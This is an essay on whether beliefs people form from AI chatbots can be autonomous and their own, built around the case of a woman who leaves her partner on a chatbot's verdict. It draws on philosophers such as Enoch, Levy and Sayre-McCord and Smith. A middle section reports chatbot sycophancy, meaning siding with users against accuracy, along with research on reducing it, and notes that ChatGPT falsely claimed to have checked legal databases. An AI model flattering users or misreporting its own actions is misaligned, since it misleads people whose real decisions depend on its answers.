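# Whether beliefs shaped by AI chatbots can be autonomous and authentic

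## What autonomy and authenticity mean, and how chatbots enter into belief

Autonomy is self-government, which means directing one's own choices, actions or thinking. A belief, value or choice is authentic when it is the person's own and not just one she happens to have. Philosophers developed both ideas with other cases in mind, such as medical consent, addiction and oppressive social norms. AI chatbots, programs that answer typed questions in fluent prose, raise the same issues because people now ask them about facts, other people, and right and wrong, and then act on the answers.

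Suppose that after a quarrel, Ana's partner goes silent for days, and when they speak again he remembers the quarrel differently from her. She describes this to a chatbot and asks whether he is manipulating her. It answers with a confident yes. Ana believes it and leaves him within the week. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses much the same case to explain its research on how conversations with AI can distort a user's judgment.

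We can ask whether Ana's belief that he manipulates her is her own or only a verdict she picked up, whether the choice to leave is hers, and whether leaving serves what she values. A yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. If the verdict is true and Ana has always meant never to live with a man who manipulated her, leaving serves her values even if she accepted the verdict without thinking about it. But suppose she weighed the verdict for a month and it was false. Both the belief and the choice seem to be hers, yet she has left a man she would have wanted to stay with.

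### Autonomy of persons, choices and beliefs

Jonathan Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, begins with the word's Greek roots, *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law). He treats autonomy as primarily a property of people, and calls a choice autonomous only when the person making it is autonomous with respect to it. He also separates global autonomy, which concerns a whole life or a long stretch of one, from local autonomy, which concerns one decision at one time. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin thought only the global notion made sense, because it seemed odd to him that a person could switch in and out of autonomy over short periods. Pugh doesn't find this odd. A doctor may explain one procedure properly, so that the patient consents to it autonomously, and then explain the next so badly that the patient's consent to it isn't autonomous. Ana, likewise, could be an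 independent woman who made this one decision badly.

An autonomous person is part-author of her life story, not just a character in it. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, David Enoch (2023) borrows this image from Joseph Raz and stresses the word "part", because circumstances nobody controls shape every life. On his account, autonomy comes in degrees, and the clearest ways to lose some of it are coercion, the removal of options, deception and manipulation, though he is more hesitant about the last. He does not include advice among them. Someone who consults experts about a pension, then makes her own decision partly on what they told her, can decide autonomously. So the mere fact that Ana asked for advice cannot be what makes her case troubling.

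People can also govern how they form beliefs. Philosophers call this epistemic autonomy, and they disagree about how valuable it is, given how much everyone must take on trust.

On an account by the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress that is now common in medical ethics, a single decision is autonomous if the person acts intentionally, with understanding, and without controlling influences that determine what she does. Pugh accepts the first two conditions but finds the third too crude. Love or conscience can leave a person feeling that she has only one option, yet neither seems to take away her autonomy. A theory of autonomy therefore has to explain which influences undermine it and why, not just list them.

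If the standard for autonomy is too demanding, people whose decisions deserve respect lose authority over their own lives. Ana's relatives, for example, might feel entitled to overrule her because she had consulted a chatbot. If the standard is too lax, a harmful decision gets the protection owed to autonomous ones, even though nobody really governed it.

### Authenticity and deeper values

Freedom from outside interference is not enough for self-government. Pugh describes Jane, a drug addict who values her career and her marriage and knows that the drugs will destroy both, yet keeps taking them. Nobody forces her, but she feels alienated from what she does, and her desire for the drugs does not reflect what she really wants. This can also happen without illness. Pugh takes from the bioethicist Rebecca Walker the case of Desiree, who feels an impulse to have cosmetic surgery but firmly believes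 it is immoral.

Both cases involve comparing a desire with a person's deeper values, the lasting commitments that guide her across many situations. Ana's might include loyalty, honesty and a refusal to let anyone push her around. Enoch, who speaks of deep commitments, leaves open what makes a commitment deep. He leans towards an idea he associates with Harry Frankfurt, that a deep commitment is one the person endorses when she reflects on her own desires. He also admits that even the deepest commitments shift, and that some of those shifts are not fully autonomous.

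Autonomy, authenticity and deep value usually go together, but one can be present without another. A man who stays in a job he hates because his employer threatens his family is not acting autonomously, though his wish to leave is authentic. A fondness for a certain cake can be authentic without being a deep value. A girl whose parents drill into her that wives should obey may guide her whole life by that commitment, which makes it a deep value. It is still doubtful whether the commitment was ever authentic.

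Theorists disagree about commitments of that sort. On substantive accounts of autonomy, a choice must accord with certain values to count as autonomous, so choosing a life of servitude may not qualify, whatever the person thinks of it. On procedural accounts, all that matters is how she came to choose. Pugh takes the procedural side, and cites John Stuart Mill's remark that a person's own way of living is best "not because it is the best, but because it is his own mode". He worries that substantive accounts merge autonomy with morality or well-being, when the concept was meant to leave people room to differ about what is good. Defenders of those accounts can reply that values absorbed from oppressive norms are not truly the person's own, even if she cannot see it, and Pugh concedes that his worry does not refute substantive accounts. In Ana's case, a procedural theorist would ask whether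 leaving fits her values, not whether those values are good.

### Two values inside autonomy

Serving a person's values is different from leaving the decision to her, as an example from Enoch shows. He imagines himself on a diet to which he is deeply committed, for the sake of his health, the people he loves and his work. A fancy dessert arrives and he gives in. He was in control throughout, but the choice falls short of full autonomy because it goes against his own commitments. Enoch calls the missing element non-alienation, which means living in line with one's deep commitments.

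Now his son, who knows how weak-willed he is, takes the dessert away. This brings the father's life closer to his commitments, but he reasonably protests because he no longer gets to decide whether he eats it. He has lost sovereignty, which is having the final say over one's own choices, whether or not they fit one's commitments.

A sister who blocked the partner's number on Ana's phone would be doing what the son does. A chatbot that only answers questions cannot intervene in this way, so Ana keeps the final say whatever it answers. Judged by sovereignty alone, her decision looks fine. The chatbot is more likely to damage her non-alienation, because she may use her final say to do something that goes against her own commitments.

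Enoch thinks a person can have both values and still lack full autonomy. Suppose he keeps kosher but is weak in the presence of bacon, and the owner of the cafeteria where he eats every day moves the bacon away from eye level to help him. He is sovereign because he can still take the bacon at no extra cost, and by not taking it he stays true to his commitments. But a good explanation of why he didn't take it has to include the owner's help. Enoch compares this to a skilled archer who hits the bullseye by fluke. On his view, full autonomy requires that a person live up to her commitments *because* the choice was hers.

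The same test applies to Ana. Suppose that leaving was right by her own standards. She may have left because she judged that he was a manipulator and she will not live with one, or because a chatbot told her to go. In the second case, she would fall short of full autonomy even though everything turned out as she would have wished.

It is less clear how far the test can be relied on. Enoch grants that his "because" cannot simply mean causation, since a colleague's kind word that morning may also have helped him resist, and so may a layout of dishes that the owner chose only for profit. The test needs a way to distinguish those causes from the owner's well-meant trick. If the difference is the owner's purpose, the test is hard to apply to a chatbot, which may have no purpose in the matter.

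### From information to action

Pugh divides autonomy into a decisional part, making up one's mind, and a practical part, acting on the result. The decisional part has a cognitive element (the person's beliefs and understanding) and a reflective element (whether she endorses the desire that moves her). Put in order, these form a chain in which Ana receives information, forms a belief from it, forms an intention based on that belief and a value, and then acts on the intention.

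Ana leaves because of a value as well as a belief. She believes that the man she lives with manipulates her, and she also holds that she should not live with a man who manipulates her. A woman with the same belief who cared above all about keeping her family together might book a counsellor instead.

A chatbot can act on this chain at four points:

- **Facts.** The answer may include the claim that long silences after a quarrel are a known tactic of control. That is either true or false, and Ana may have no quick way to tell.
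- **Framing.** The same silence can go down as "punishing you" or as "needing time to cool off", and the choice between the phrases can settle the matter before any new fact comes in. The chatbot has only Ana's account to work from, so a frame that she brought to the conversation can come back to her looking like a second opinion.
- **Standards of evaluation.** The answer may rank her concerns for her. In Anthropic's version of the case, the chatbot tells the user to put self-protection before communication, which may displace values that she actually holds.
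- **The wording of the act.** Ana asks for help with the message to her partner and sends the draft as it stands. Anthropic's example is a confrontational message that the user might not have written herself and may come to regret.

If Ana believes a false claim from a chatbot, the error enters the cognitive element and carries through to her intention and her act, even if she reasons perfectly from that claim. If she adopts a standard from the chatbot without noticing, her beliefs may stay accurate while what she wants to do about them changes. A message the chatbot drafts for her may change neither her beliefs nor her values, but she may still end the relationship in a tone she would never have used herself.

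None of this has to be harmful. Pugh includes abilities in practical autonomy, under the term "positive freedom". A woman who has known for a year that she wants to leave but cannot find the words may well govern her life better with a chatbot's draft.

### How many people ask, and what training rewards

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced at the end of July 2026 that its models had reached more than one billion active users, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. Two months later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Rocha's *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas* (2026). People also use ChatGPT more over time. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption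 has expanded* (2026).

Only a small share of chatbot use resembles Ana's question. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and narrowed them to about 639,000 from distinct users. In about 6% of these, people asked what they themselves should do ("Should I…?") rather than for information in general. Of those conversations, 27% concerned health and wellness, 26% work, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Relationship guidance therefore made up less than 1% of the sample, or roughly 4,500 conversations. Claude's users are not a cross-section of the public, so these shares may not carry over to ChatGPT, but even a much smaller share of a billion users would be many people asking questions like Ana's.

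A chatbot might side with Ana too readily partly because of how developers build it. They first train a language model to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Then, usually, people compare alternative replies, and the developers tune the model to produce more of the kind that people prefer. Nobody in this process can check a reply against the facts about her partner. If raters like hearing that they are right, the tuning rewards agreement whether or not it is accurate. Researchers use the term sycophancy for the resulting tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

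Anthropic found some evidence that users approve of such conversations: Claude conversations with a marked potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions had an above-average rate of thumbs-up ratings. This evidence is only suggestive, because the ratings record how users felt in the moment and come only from those who chose to leave feedback. It also does not test how training on ratings affects a model.

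Sycophancy seems to be more common in conversations about relationships. In the guidance study, an automatic grader found it in 25% of those conversations, compared with 9% of all guidance conversations. One of Anthropic's examples is agreeing, after hearing only one side, that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. To train against this, the company wrote artificial relationship scenarios, had the model produce two responses to each, and had a separate copy of Claude, rather than people, grade them against the company's written principles for how Claude should behave. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models trained this way, was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor in relationship guidance when both were tested on continuing conversations in which an earlier version had been sycophantic. Many other things changed between the two models, and Anthropic does not claim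 to know how much of the improvement came from the new training.

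## Whether relying on a chatbot's answer makes a belief less autonomous

Ana believed that her partner was manipulating her because a chatbot said so when she asked. Philosophers call this deference, which means believing something because a source says so, without working it out oneself. Under an old ideal of thinking for oneself, deference is a failing. Immanuel Kant thought people were intellectually immature if they could not use their own understanding without someone else's help, and John Locke held that other people's opinions give us no knowledge even when they are true. Matheson and Lougheed (2022) cite both in their *Introduction* to a book on epistemic autonomy, and add that many philosophers see making students autonomous as one of the main goals of higher education.

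Nobody can meet the ideal of thinking for oneself if it is taken literally. Levy (2023) points out in *Against Intellectual Autonomy* that we know most of what we know because somebody told us. This includes what we know about distant places and past centuries, but also about our own country's politics, whether a lump is dangerous and why the car is making a strange noise. Even new discoveries rarely come from one person working alone. Anyone who cares about the truth therefore seems to have a standing reason not to think for herself, because someone else is nearly always better placed to find the answer. Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, treats this as a conflict between two things we value, autonomy and the love of truth.

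Suppose Ana takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a headache. It answers no, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. Later her country goes to war, and she asks whether the war is just. It answers yes. She believes both answers but could not defend either. Many people would be more uneasy about her belief about the war, and researchers on the University of Oxford's *Epistemic Autonomy* project likewise write that deferring to others about facts seems much less problematic than deferring to them about values.

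### Enoch's argument

Enoch denies that autonomy has the kind of value in belief that it has in action. He set out his case in a 2023 draft, *Why Isn't (Purely) Epistemic Autonomy of Value?*, which he described as very much a work in progress. It goes roughly like this:

1. With some decisions, it makes sense to accept a worse result in order to make the decision oneself.
2. This is because autonomy is worth something in itself, and isn't just a way of getting good results.
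3. With beliefs, it never makes sense (as far as evidence and truth go) to ignore a source one knows to be more reliable in order to make up one's own mind.
4. So autonomy does not have that kind of value in belief.

The opening premise doesn't fit every decision. Enoch is happy to let an expert choose his retirement savings plan, because all he wants is a good plan. But he might sensibly refuse to let his mother choose his romantic partner, even if she would choose better than he would. If he were terrible at choosing and she could guarantee lifelong bliss, though, it might be rational to let her decide.

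In an example about belief, Enoch imagines that he has looked at a formula and thinks it is a theorem, but a colleague who is much better at mathematics tells him it isn't. If he sticks to his view because he wants to think for himself, he resembles someone who judges the temperature of a liquid with a finger despite having a thermometer he knows is more accurate. Enoch might turn out to be right about the formula, but he wouldn't have known that it was a theorem.

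Belief and action differ partly because of coherence. Enoch would have to believe both that the formula is a theorem and that it probably isn't, whereas the man who turns down his mother's candidate can consistently think that her candidate is the better partner and still prefer a slightly worse one he chose himself. But Enoch doesn't think this explains much, since it works only if autonomy already matters in choosing. He finds a better explanation in the variety of values involved. Partners can be good in many ways that nobody can rank on one scale, and even the worse candidate has some good qualities. Beliefs can be good in far fewer ways, such as being true, accurate, or perhaps part of understanding something, so there is less room for personal style. Enoch does allow for some, since one person may risk more mistakes to have more true beliefs, while another believes very little for fear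 of being wrong.

The argument fits the warfarin question well. If Ana knows that the chatbot is better than she is at drug interactions, going with a hunch that one ibuprofen can't hurt would be like using her finger. Her original case raises two questions. Whether her partner is manipulating her is a matter of belief, so on Enoch's view she loses nothing by taking the verdict from a better judge, if she has one. Whether to leave him is a decision she has reason to make herself, even if someone else would decide better. If the chatbot replies that he is manipulating her and that she should leave, it answers both questions at once, and she may not notice where one answer stops and the other starts.

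Enoch allows deference even on moral questions, such as the one about the war. He thinks it problematic to accept a worse moral decision just to make it oneself, and he has defended moral deference elsewhere. So if Ana knew that a source was better than she is at judging wars, she should believe it. If something is wrong with her taking the chatbot's word, it must be something other than the mere fact that she deferred.

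### Whole lives, and the powerful

All this concerns one belief at a time. Enoch agrees that a life without thinking for oneself would be poorer, other things being equal. He also recognizes that this is hard to reconcile with the rest of his view, because someone could defer correctly on every occasion and end up with that life. He compares this to the philosopher Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, in which a series of reasonable steps leads to a plainly irrational result. Ana could hardly have deferred on every occasion to an encyclopedia, or to a clever friend who wasn't always available, but she could do so with a chatbot. Some researchers already speak of belief offloading, which means letting an outside system form, maintain or revise one's beliefs.

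Enoch's tentative solution draws on an idea from the social theorist Jon Elster, that we can reach some states only while aiming at something else. Sleep and spontaneity are examples. Enoch finds it plausible that autonomy is often like this too. Someone thinks autonomously by using her own methods to try to find out what is true, not by trying to be autonomous. If so, epistemic autonomy could be worth having even though it never gives Ana a reason to ignore a better source. It might give her a reason to arrange her life to do some of her own thinking, for instance by reading about the war before she asks anyone what to make of it.

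He also suspects that much of the appeal of thinking for oneself comes from a justified fear of letting powerful people think for us. He notes that politicians seldom care which theorems people believe, but all of them had a stake in whether Israelis thought the government's proposed judicial overhaul was anti-democratic. He sets this fear aside because his question is about deferring to reliable sources, not powerful ones.

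It is easy to set power aside for a thermometer but not for a chatbot, because the company that trains the chatbot can change its answers and has interests of its own, as do the governments that the company answers to. Hardly anyone gains if Ana gets the wrong answer about warfarin, but plenty of people would like to influence what she thinks about the war. Coeckelbergh (2025) observes in *AI and Epistemic Agency* that some people and organisations have more power than others to define what counts as true and to shape what others believe. So Enoch's concession about the powerful, a side issue in his draft, applies directly to the war question.

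### Autonomy by degrees, or a different virtue

Enoch's test is whether autonomy or truth should take priority when they conflict. They may conflict less often if trusting a good source is part of being autonomous. Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026) take this view in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*. They reject both extreme and weak forms of the self-reliant ideal, which they call epistemic egoism. They treat epistemic autonomy as a cluster of features that come in degrees. An autonomous believer figures things out herself, trusts others when she has good reason to, forms beliefs without bypassing her own cognitive abilities, and believes conscientiously.

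In their example, two people called Agnes both use Grammarly, a program that corrects writing. One is nine years old and has minimal autonomy in using it, while the other, a professional editor, keeps a high degree of autonomy. Even if both get the same correction, presumably the editor can tell whether it is a good one and the child can't.

A pharmacist who asked a chatbot the warfarin question would be like the editor. Ana is more like the child, because she can't work out the answer herself, although her trust in the chatbot may still be well founded if she has compared a few of its earlier answers with the leaflets in the packets. On the war, she is unlike the child, because she can think about self-defence and civilian deaths as well as most adults. When she simply accepts the chatbot's verdict, she bypasses abilities that she has. This is a reason for unease about her belief about the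 war, and it doesn't depend on any special rule for moral questions.

This account also weakens Enoch's conclusion. If well-placed trust is part of autonomy, then a person who ignores the thermometer is less autonomous for doing so, and Enoch's argument shows only that self-reliance has no value of its own in belief. But an account that gives autonomy several features needs some way to weigh them. Ana's belief about ibuprofen may score low on figuring things out and high on well-placed trust, and whether it is autonomous overall depends on how much each counts.

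Bracker and van Woudenberg also warn of "autonomy self-deception", in which people keep up an illusion of competence while becoming dependent. After a year of asking a chatbot about her medicines, Ana might think she knows about drug interactions when she only knows where to look up the answers.

Levy would drop the word "autonomy" here. He imagines a planet like ours where philosophers praise a virtue called "shouting down", defined as knowing when, how and how far to refuse other people a hearing. They agree with us about every case, including the many in which one ought to listen politely, but the name would still make them a little too quick to silence people. Levy thinks "intellectual autonomy" is nearly as bad a name, because the virtue consists mostly of thinking with other people or deferring to them. As a sign of the harm, he cites the slogan "do your own research". When conspiracy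 theorists use it, their critics mock them for not having really done any research, but do not question the ideal itself.

Levy would replace "autonomy" with "intellectual interdependence", a term he takes from Heather Battaly. She regards interdependence as a second virtue that works alongside autonomy, whereas Levy thinks it is enough by itself. Matheson defends the older term in *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy*, describing the autonomous person as a good "executive" of her intellectual life, who relies on others when appropriate but also tries to understand things and is willing to do the work. Levy answers that someone could defend the term "shouting down" in the same way.

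Levy worried about people who trust themselves too much and experts too little, and "interdependence" is a useful corrective for them. Ana doesn't need to be told to consult someone. If the more common mistake with chatbots is asking too soon, Matheson's wording is the better reminder because it mentions the work. Levy himself has gone back to the word "autonomy". In *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others* (October 2026), Carter and Levy argue that any epistemic autonomy worth valuing requires dependence on other people and on tools and technology.

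Linda Zagzebski's position also suggests that much of this dispute is about words. According to Enoch, she calls the ideal of epistemic autonomy incoherent but accepts a related ideal of "intellectual autonomy". Enoch also rejects epistemic autonomy, but he doesn't accept much of her reasoning and isn't sure they mean the same thing by the term. All of these philosophers would let Ana rely on a trustworthy source, so a great deal depends on whether a chatbot is trustworthy and whether she can tell.

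### Whether a user can judge a chatbot's reliability

Enoch's argument applies only to a source that one *knows* to be more reliable. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, finds that the usual ways of judging a source's reliability work badly for chatbots. Developers often recommend openness about how a system works, but companies keep many of the details secret, and a user who had all of them still couldn't work out how likely a given answer is to be true.

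A reliability score has its own problems. A score for ChatGPT would not show how reliable Google's Gemini is. Developers also change the same chatbot between visits, and its accuracy varies with the topic and the exact wording of the question. If it stops giving a well-known wrong answer, the user can't tell whether it has improved in general or developers have fixed only that mistake. A thermometer is much easier to assess because it does one thing and anyone can compare it with another thermometer.

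Magnus also argues that a chatbot cannot be an authority. When we take a person's word, we assume that she is competent and sincere. He says a chatbot has no beliefs to be sincere about, and he calls its output "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of speech produced with no concern for whether it is true. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had replied that it had double-checked the legal databases, which it could not access.

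This part of Magnus's case is weaker. A thermometer has no concern for the truth either, and we are right to trust it. He himself believes a shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock. So indifference to truth can't by itself rule out trusting a chatbot, and we should look at its record instead. The story of the lawyers is also out of date, since a chatbot that can open a database can check a citation. His points about measuring reliability have held up better, because they don't depend on how often a chatbot is wrong.

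The difficulty varies by question, though. Testers could ask a particular version of a chatbot about thousands of pairs of drugs and compare its answers with a standard reference work. If the results were good, Ana would have a decent reason to trust that version about ibuprofen, at least until the company replaced it. There is no such reference work for whether a war is just. Testers could compare the chatbot's verdicts with those of a panel of ethicists, or with public opinion, but they would first have to decide whose judgment to treat as correct.

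This explains much of the difference between the two cases. Under Enoch's rule, Ana should follow a source that she knows to be better than she is. She doesn't know of a source that is better than she is at judging whether the war is just, so the rule doesn't apply, and thinking for herself isn't like using her finger. Part of the question is factual, such as who attacked first and how many civilians have died. She may well have a better source on those points than her own impressions. She can defer to it on the facts and still judge for herself whether the aims of the war justify the deaths.

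In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) argues that trusting generative AI (the kind of AI behind chatbots) is no route to knowledge, however accurate it generally is, because it isn't safe, meaning that it could easily have failed. He imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. The parachute is statistically reliable but unsafe. Magnus's remark about wording suggests one way the chatbot's answer to Ana could be unsafe too. If the chatbot would have approved the ibuprofen had she asked about "just one tablet", she was lucky to get the right answer.

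If Pritchard is right, Ana shouldn't claim to *know* that the combination is dangerous. But her own hunch is no safer, so she has no reason to rely on it instead. She does have a reason to call a pharmacist, but that also means relying on someone else.

In practice she may not feel the need to ring. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues argue in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that users should match their trust to how trustworthy a chatbot is, but that this is hard because its workings are hidden and its conversation flows so easily that some users trust it too much. When one of the researchers asked ChatGPT in March 2023 when the *Mona Lisa* was painted, it answered 1802, three centuries too late. Chatbots have changed a great deal since then, but a wrong answer still looks the same as a right one. The answers Ana got about warfarin and about the war sounded equally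 assured, although she had far better grounds for trusting one of them.

### Correct answers without understanding

As chatbots' answers become more dependable, people have less incentive to understand them. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes merely reliable information from reflective knowledge, in which a person has a true belief and also has access to good reasons for it. A reader can get a correct answer from a chatbot without understanding why it is correct. Hila expects people who give up understanding to become worse at their professional and civic duties. The argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how large the effect is.

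Hila allows a person who can't assess the reasons for a claim to rely on a source, provided that she keeps checking how reliable it is. The duty to assess reasons and check sources applies within her own area of competence. By that standard, Ana may take the ibuprofen answer on trust, but her pharmacist should want to know why it is right. If judging a war is part of being a citizen, Ana should also want reasons for what the chatbot tells her about one.

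Levy reports Matheson's argument that someone who has thought a question through can deal better with later evidence against her view. A person who merely accepted a verdict can't tell whether her source had already taken that evidence into account. Suppose a chatbot tells Ana not to take ibuprofen with warfarin, and she then hears that a neighbour took both for years without trouble. If she understands that each drug adds to the risk of bleeding, and that not everyone at risk is harmed, the story won't sway her. If she has only the chatbot's answer, she may start to doubt it. Or suppose she believes that a war was just, and then learns that her government staged the attack that began it. If her reason was that the war was fought in self-defence, she would see that her belief was in trouble. If she had only accepted a verdict, she couldn't tell whether the discovery mattered.

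Ana will also find it hard to answer for her belief to others. Levy mentions Alessandra Tanesini's view that only people who are answerable for their beliefs count as informants, while anything else is merely a source of information. When Ana tells a friend that the war is just but can't say why, the friend gets nothing from her that the chatbot couldn't have provided.

Unlike a thermometer, a chatbot can give an explanation, so Ana could ask for one. Levy notes that some philosophers, including Zagzebski and Pritchard, hold that testimony can't convey understanding. Others disagree, but even if Zagzebski and Pritchard are right, an explanation can give Ana ideas to use in her own reasoning.

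*Epistemic Autonomy & LLM-Enhanced Deliberation*, a talk at a July 2026 conference on autonomy, argued that such exchanges can help people consider the relevant reasons more fully, but can also lead a person to adopt the other side's wording too early, as if it expressed what she had thought all along. Ana might begin with a vague discomfort about the war and come away believing that it involves "disproportionate force". That is a respectable reason to oppose a war, but perhaps she had been bothered because the government lied about it.

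### When millions of people ask the same few systems

So far, only Ana has deferred to the chatbot. If everyone does, each person may become more accurate while the group becomes less accurate. The Condorcet jury theorem, which Levy mentions as one possible reason to value independent thinkers, shows how. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all instead believe a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, each person becomes much more accurate, but the majority is right only 90% of the time. When the chatbot is wrong, all 101 people are wrong, so none of them notices the mistake.

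Real people read the same newspapers and talk to each other, so their mistakes are never fully independent and the true loss would be smaller. Even so, each of the 101 is right to follow Enoch's rule, but they do worse as a group when they all follow it. Enoch can accept this, because he allows that there may be practical reasons to think for oneself that have nothing to do with whether a particular belief is justified. One of his examples is that a field may depend on its experts forming their opinions partly independently instead of all relying on the best expert. But to act on that kind of reason, Ana would have to accept a less accurate belief for everyone else's benefit, which is a lot to ask of someone who has a headache and takes warfarin.

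Patients don't need to work out drug interactions for themselves. Pharmacists, regulators and reference works check them independently of what patients believe, and can catch a chatbot's mistake as long as they don't all rely on the same chatbot. Judgments about a war have no such independent check, so they depend on citizens arguing with one another. If most citizens get their view from the same two or three systems, they have much less to argue about.

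Changing one's mind later may also be harder than it sounds. Coeckelbergh, who writes mainly about social media and machine learning, discusses epistemic agency, the control people have over forming and revising their beliefs. He adapts the example of Claire, who grew up in a racist environment and now wants to shed the belief that white people are superior. If the information AI gives her is mostly statistical, such as a correlation between skin colour and success with no account of its causes, it will tend to reinforce that belief. She can still look further, but that takes more effort than keeping the old belief.

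A chatbot needn't have this effect. Claire could ask it what causes the correlation and get a good answer. But she has a motive to ask because she already wants to change her mind. Someone who got her view of the war from a chatbot, and hears the same view from friends who also consulted it, has little to prompt her to ask again.

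## What makes a belief a person's own

A belief that Ana took from a chatbot may stay with her long after she has forgotten the conversation. Suppose a year has passed since she left her partner, and she still believes that he manipulated her. She has warned her sister about men who go quiet after a quarrel, and after a third date she stopped seeing someone who did this. The belief now seems as much a part of her as her politics, though she got it from a program whose only information about her partner was what she had typed.

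Whether a belief is authentic depends on what makes it a person's own. Philosophers have written much more about this question for desires than for beliefs, so most answers start with desires.

### From desires to beliefs

Jane, the addict in Pugh's example, wants the drugs but wishes she didn't. Harry Frankfurt's account explains why we might say that this desire isn't really hers. On his view, a desire is a person's own if she has a higher-order desire (a desire about a desire) for it to move her all the way to action, and she isn't, at some still higher level, averse to wanting that. Jane would prefer her craving to have no effect on what she does, so on this view it isn't her own. Frankfurt also holds that people act autonomously when they act on desires they have endorsed in this way.

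In *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, Sayre-McCord and Smith argue that people can own beliefs as well as desires, but that Frankfurt's test works badly for beliefs. By that test, Ana's belief about her partner is her own if she wants to hold it and wants it to guide what she does. Suppose he bores her and she would like a respectable reason to leave. She then wants to believe that he manipulates her, and wants that belief to lead her to leave, so it passes the test even though it is wishful thinking. If she instead desperately wanted not to believe it, and believed it only because she had read his messages to a friend, it would fail the test despite having a much better claim to be her own.

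Replacing the wanting with a higher-order belief doesn't help. On this view, Ana owns her belief if she believes that she has it and that it affects what she does. But Sayre-McCord and Smith doubt that a belief has to affect action to be someone's own, and they think people can own beliefs they don't realise they have.

They find Michael Bratman's version of the account the most plausible. Bratman proposes that a desire is a person's own if she has a policy of treating it as giving her reasons. He discusses only desires, but the idea extends naturally to beliefs: a person owns a belief if she has a policy of treating its content as a reason. Ana would own her belief "he manipulates me" if she had settled on treating its content as a reason when she decides whether to answer his calls or what to tell their friends, whether or not she wants it to be true.

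But people can treat something as a reason without believing that it is one. A defence lawyer, for example, may reason from her client's innocence without thinking him innocent. If Ana can have a policy of treating a belief as a reason without judging that it gives her one, the policy doesn't make the belief her own in any important sense. Perhaps anyone who really has such a policy must also make that judgment. But then it is hard to see what the policy adds to the judgment, which Bratman had hoped to do without. His view also does little to separate good cases from bad ones, since Ana could firmly resolve to act on the chatbot's verdict without having thought about it.

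### Robust and fragile beliefs

Sayre-McCord and Smith begin their own account by noting that beliefs vary in degree and stability. Degree is how confident a person is at a given time, which her bets would reveal. Stability is how well that confidence holds up as she has new experiences, takes in information and reflects.

On one account, a belief is a person's own if it is robust, meaning that little would change it. For example, a mother might be equally confident that the Sydney Swans are the strongest team in Australian Rules football and that her son is a responsible supermarket employee. She might bet the same amount on each. But a few heavy defeats would change her mind about the Swans, while almost nothing would change her mind about her son. On this account, the belief about her son is her own, but her fragile belief about the Swans is not.

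A robust belief counts as a person's own whatever makes it robust, because her robust beliefs together make up her distinctive view of the world. Some beliefs are robust because the person has looked thoroughly for evidence and found a great deal of it, and others because of a common bias or even brainwashing. The mother's belief about her son is robust because she clings to it and would explain away any complaint from the store manager. It still counts as her own, because anyone describing her would have to mention it.

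The account fits Ana's belief well. Sayre-McCord and Smith say that the beliefs that shape our sense of who we are include beliefs about our own past, which we rehearse and retell, especially with people close to us. Ana has spent a year telling her friends how she got away from a manipulator.

A person can feel certain of a belief that is not yet her own. If she feels certain one night, but a phone call the next morning would change her mind, the belief is not yet hers. People can also be wrong about which beliefs are their own. An enthusiast who moves from fad to fad may say each time that he has finally found what he was looking for, and be wrong. A man may sincerely deny that he has sexist beliefs, though they show in everything he does and would survive any argument. Those beliefs are his own even if he doesn't recognise them.

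The obvious objection is that a brainwashed person's beliefs should not count as her own. Sayre-McCord and Smith reply that owning a belief is only a fact about someone's psychology and doesn't make the belief rational or the person autonomous. They think Frankfurt conflates these things. An alcoholic may sincerely wish that her desire to drink had no effect on her, but the desire can still be a central part of who she is, and disowning it would be disingenuous. They hold that an autonomous person must also act in accordance with her values and because of them, and that her values and the beliefs she acts on must respond to the reasons available to her. Her beliefs don't have to be true. The mother owns her belief about her son, but if she recommends him for a job because of it, she doesn't recommend him autonomously.

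A harder case for Sayre-McCord and Smith is someone who thinks well in a changing situation. A detective who revises her view of the murder with each new witness has no robust belief about who did it, so on their account none of those beliefs is her own, even though she is thinking for herself as well as anyone could. Sayre-McCord and Smith accept this sort of result and say that fragile beliefs are not defective. Their position is consistent, but it suggests that by "one's own" they mean something close to "characteristic of the person". In another sense, the detective clearly owns her current theory, because she worked it out and can defend it.

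### Handing a belief over

People have long used objects to save mental effort, for example by storing passwords on a computer instead of memorising them. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, argue that people can offload beliefs onto chatbots too, and that this is more serious. A belief is a commitment as well as a piece of information. It guides what a person does and infers, and others can hold her to account for it. They set three conditions for offloading a belief:

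- Dependence: the person accepts a claim at least partly because of how the chatbot framed it, put it together or recommended it.
- Commitment: she reasons from the claim, or acts in ways that presuppose it.
- Sustained conformity: her later reasoning and actions stay in line with the chatbot's original answer.

In the main example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, a British supermarket with a posh reputation. She takes the suggestion (dependence) and shops there (commitment). She keeps going back (sustained conformity), until other people see her as one of the posh set and she starts to see herself that way. Months later, a friend mentions ALDI, which is cheaper and is where most of their friends shop. She would have chosen a store like ALDI if she had thought about which one fitted her existing beliefs.

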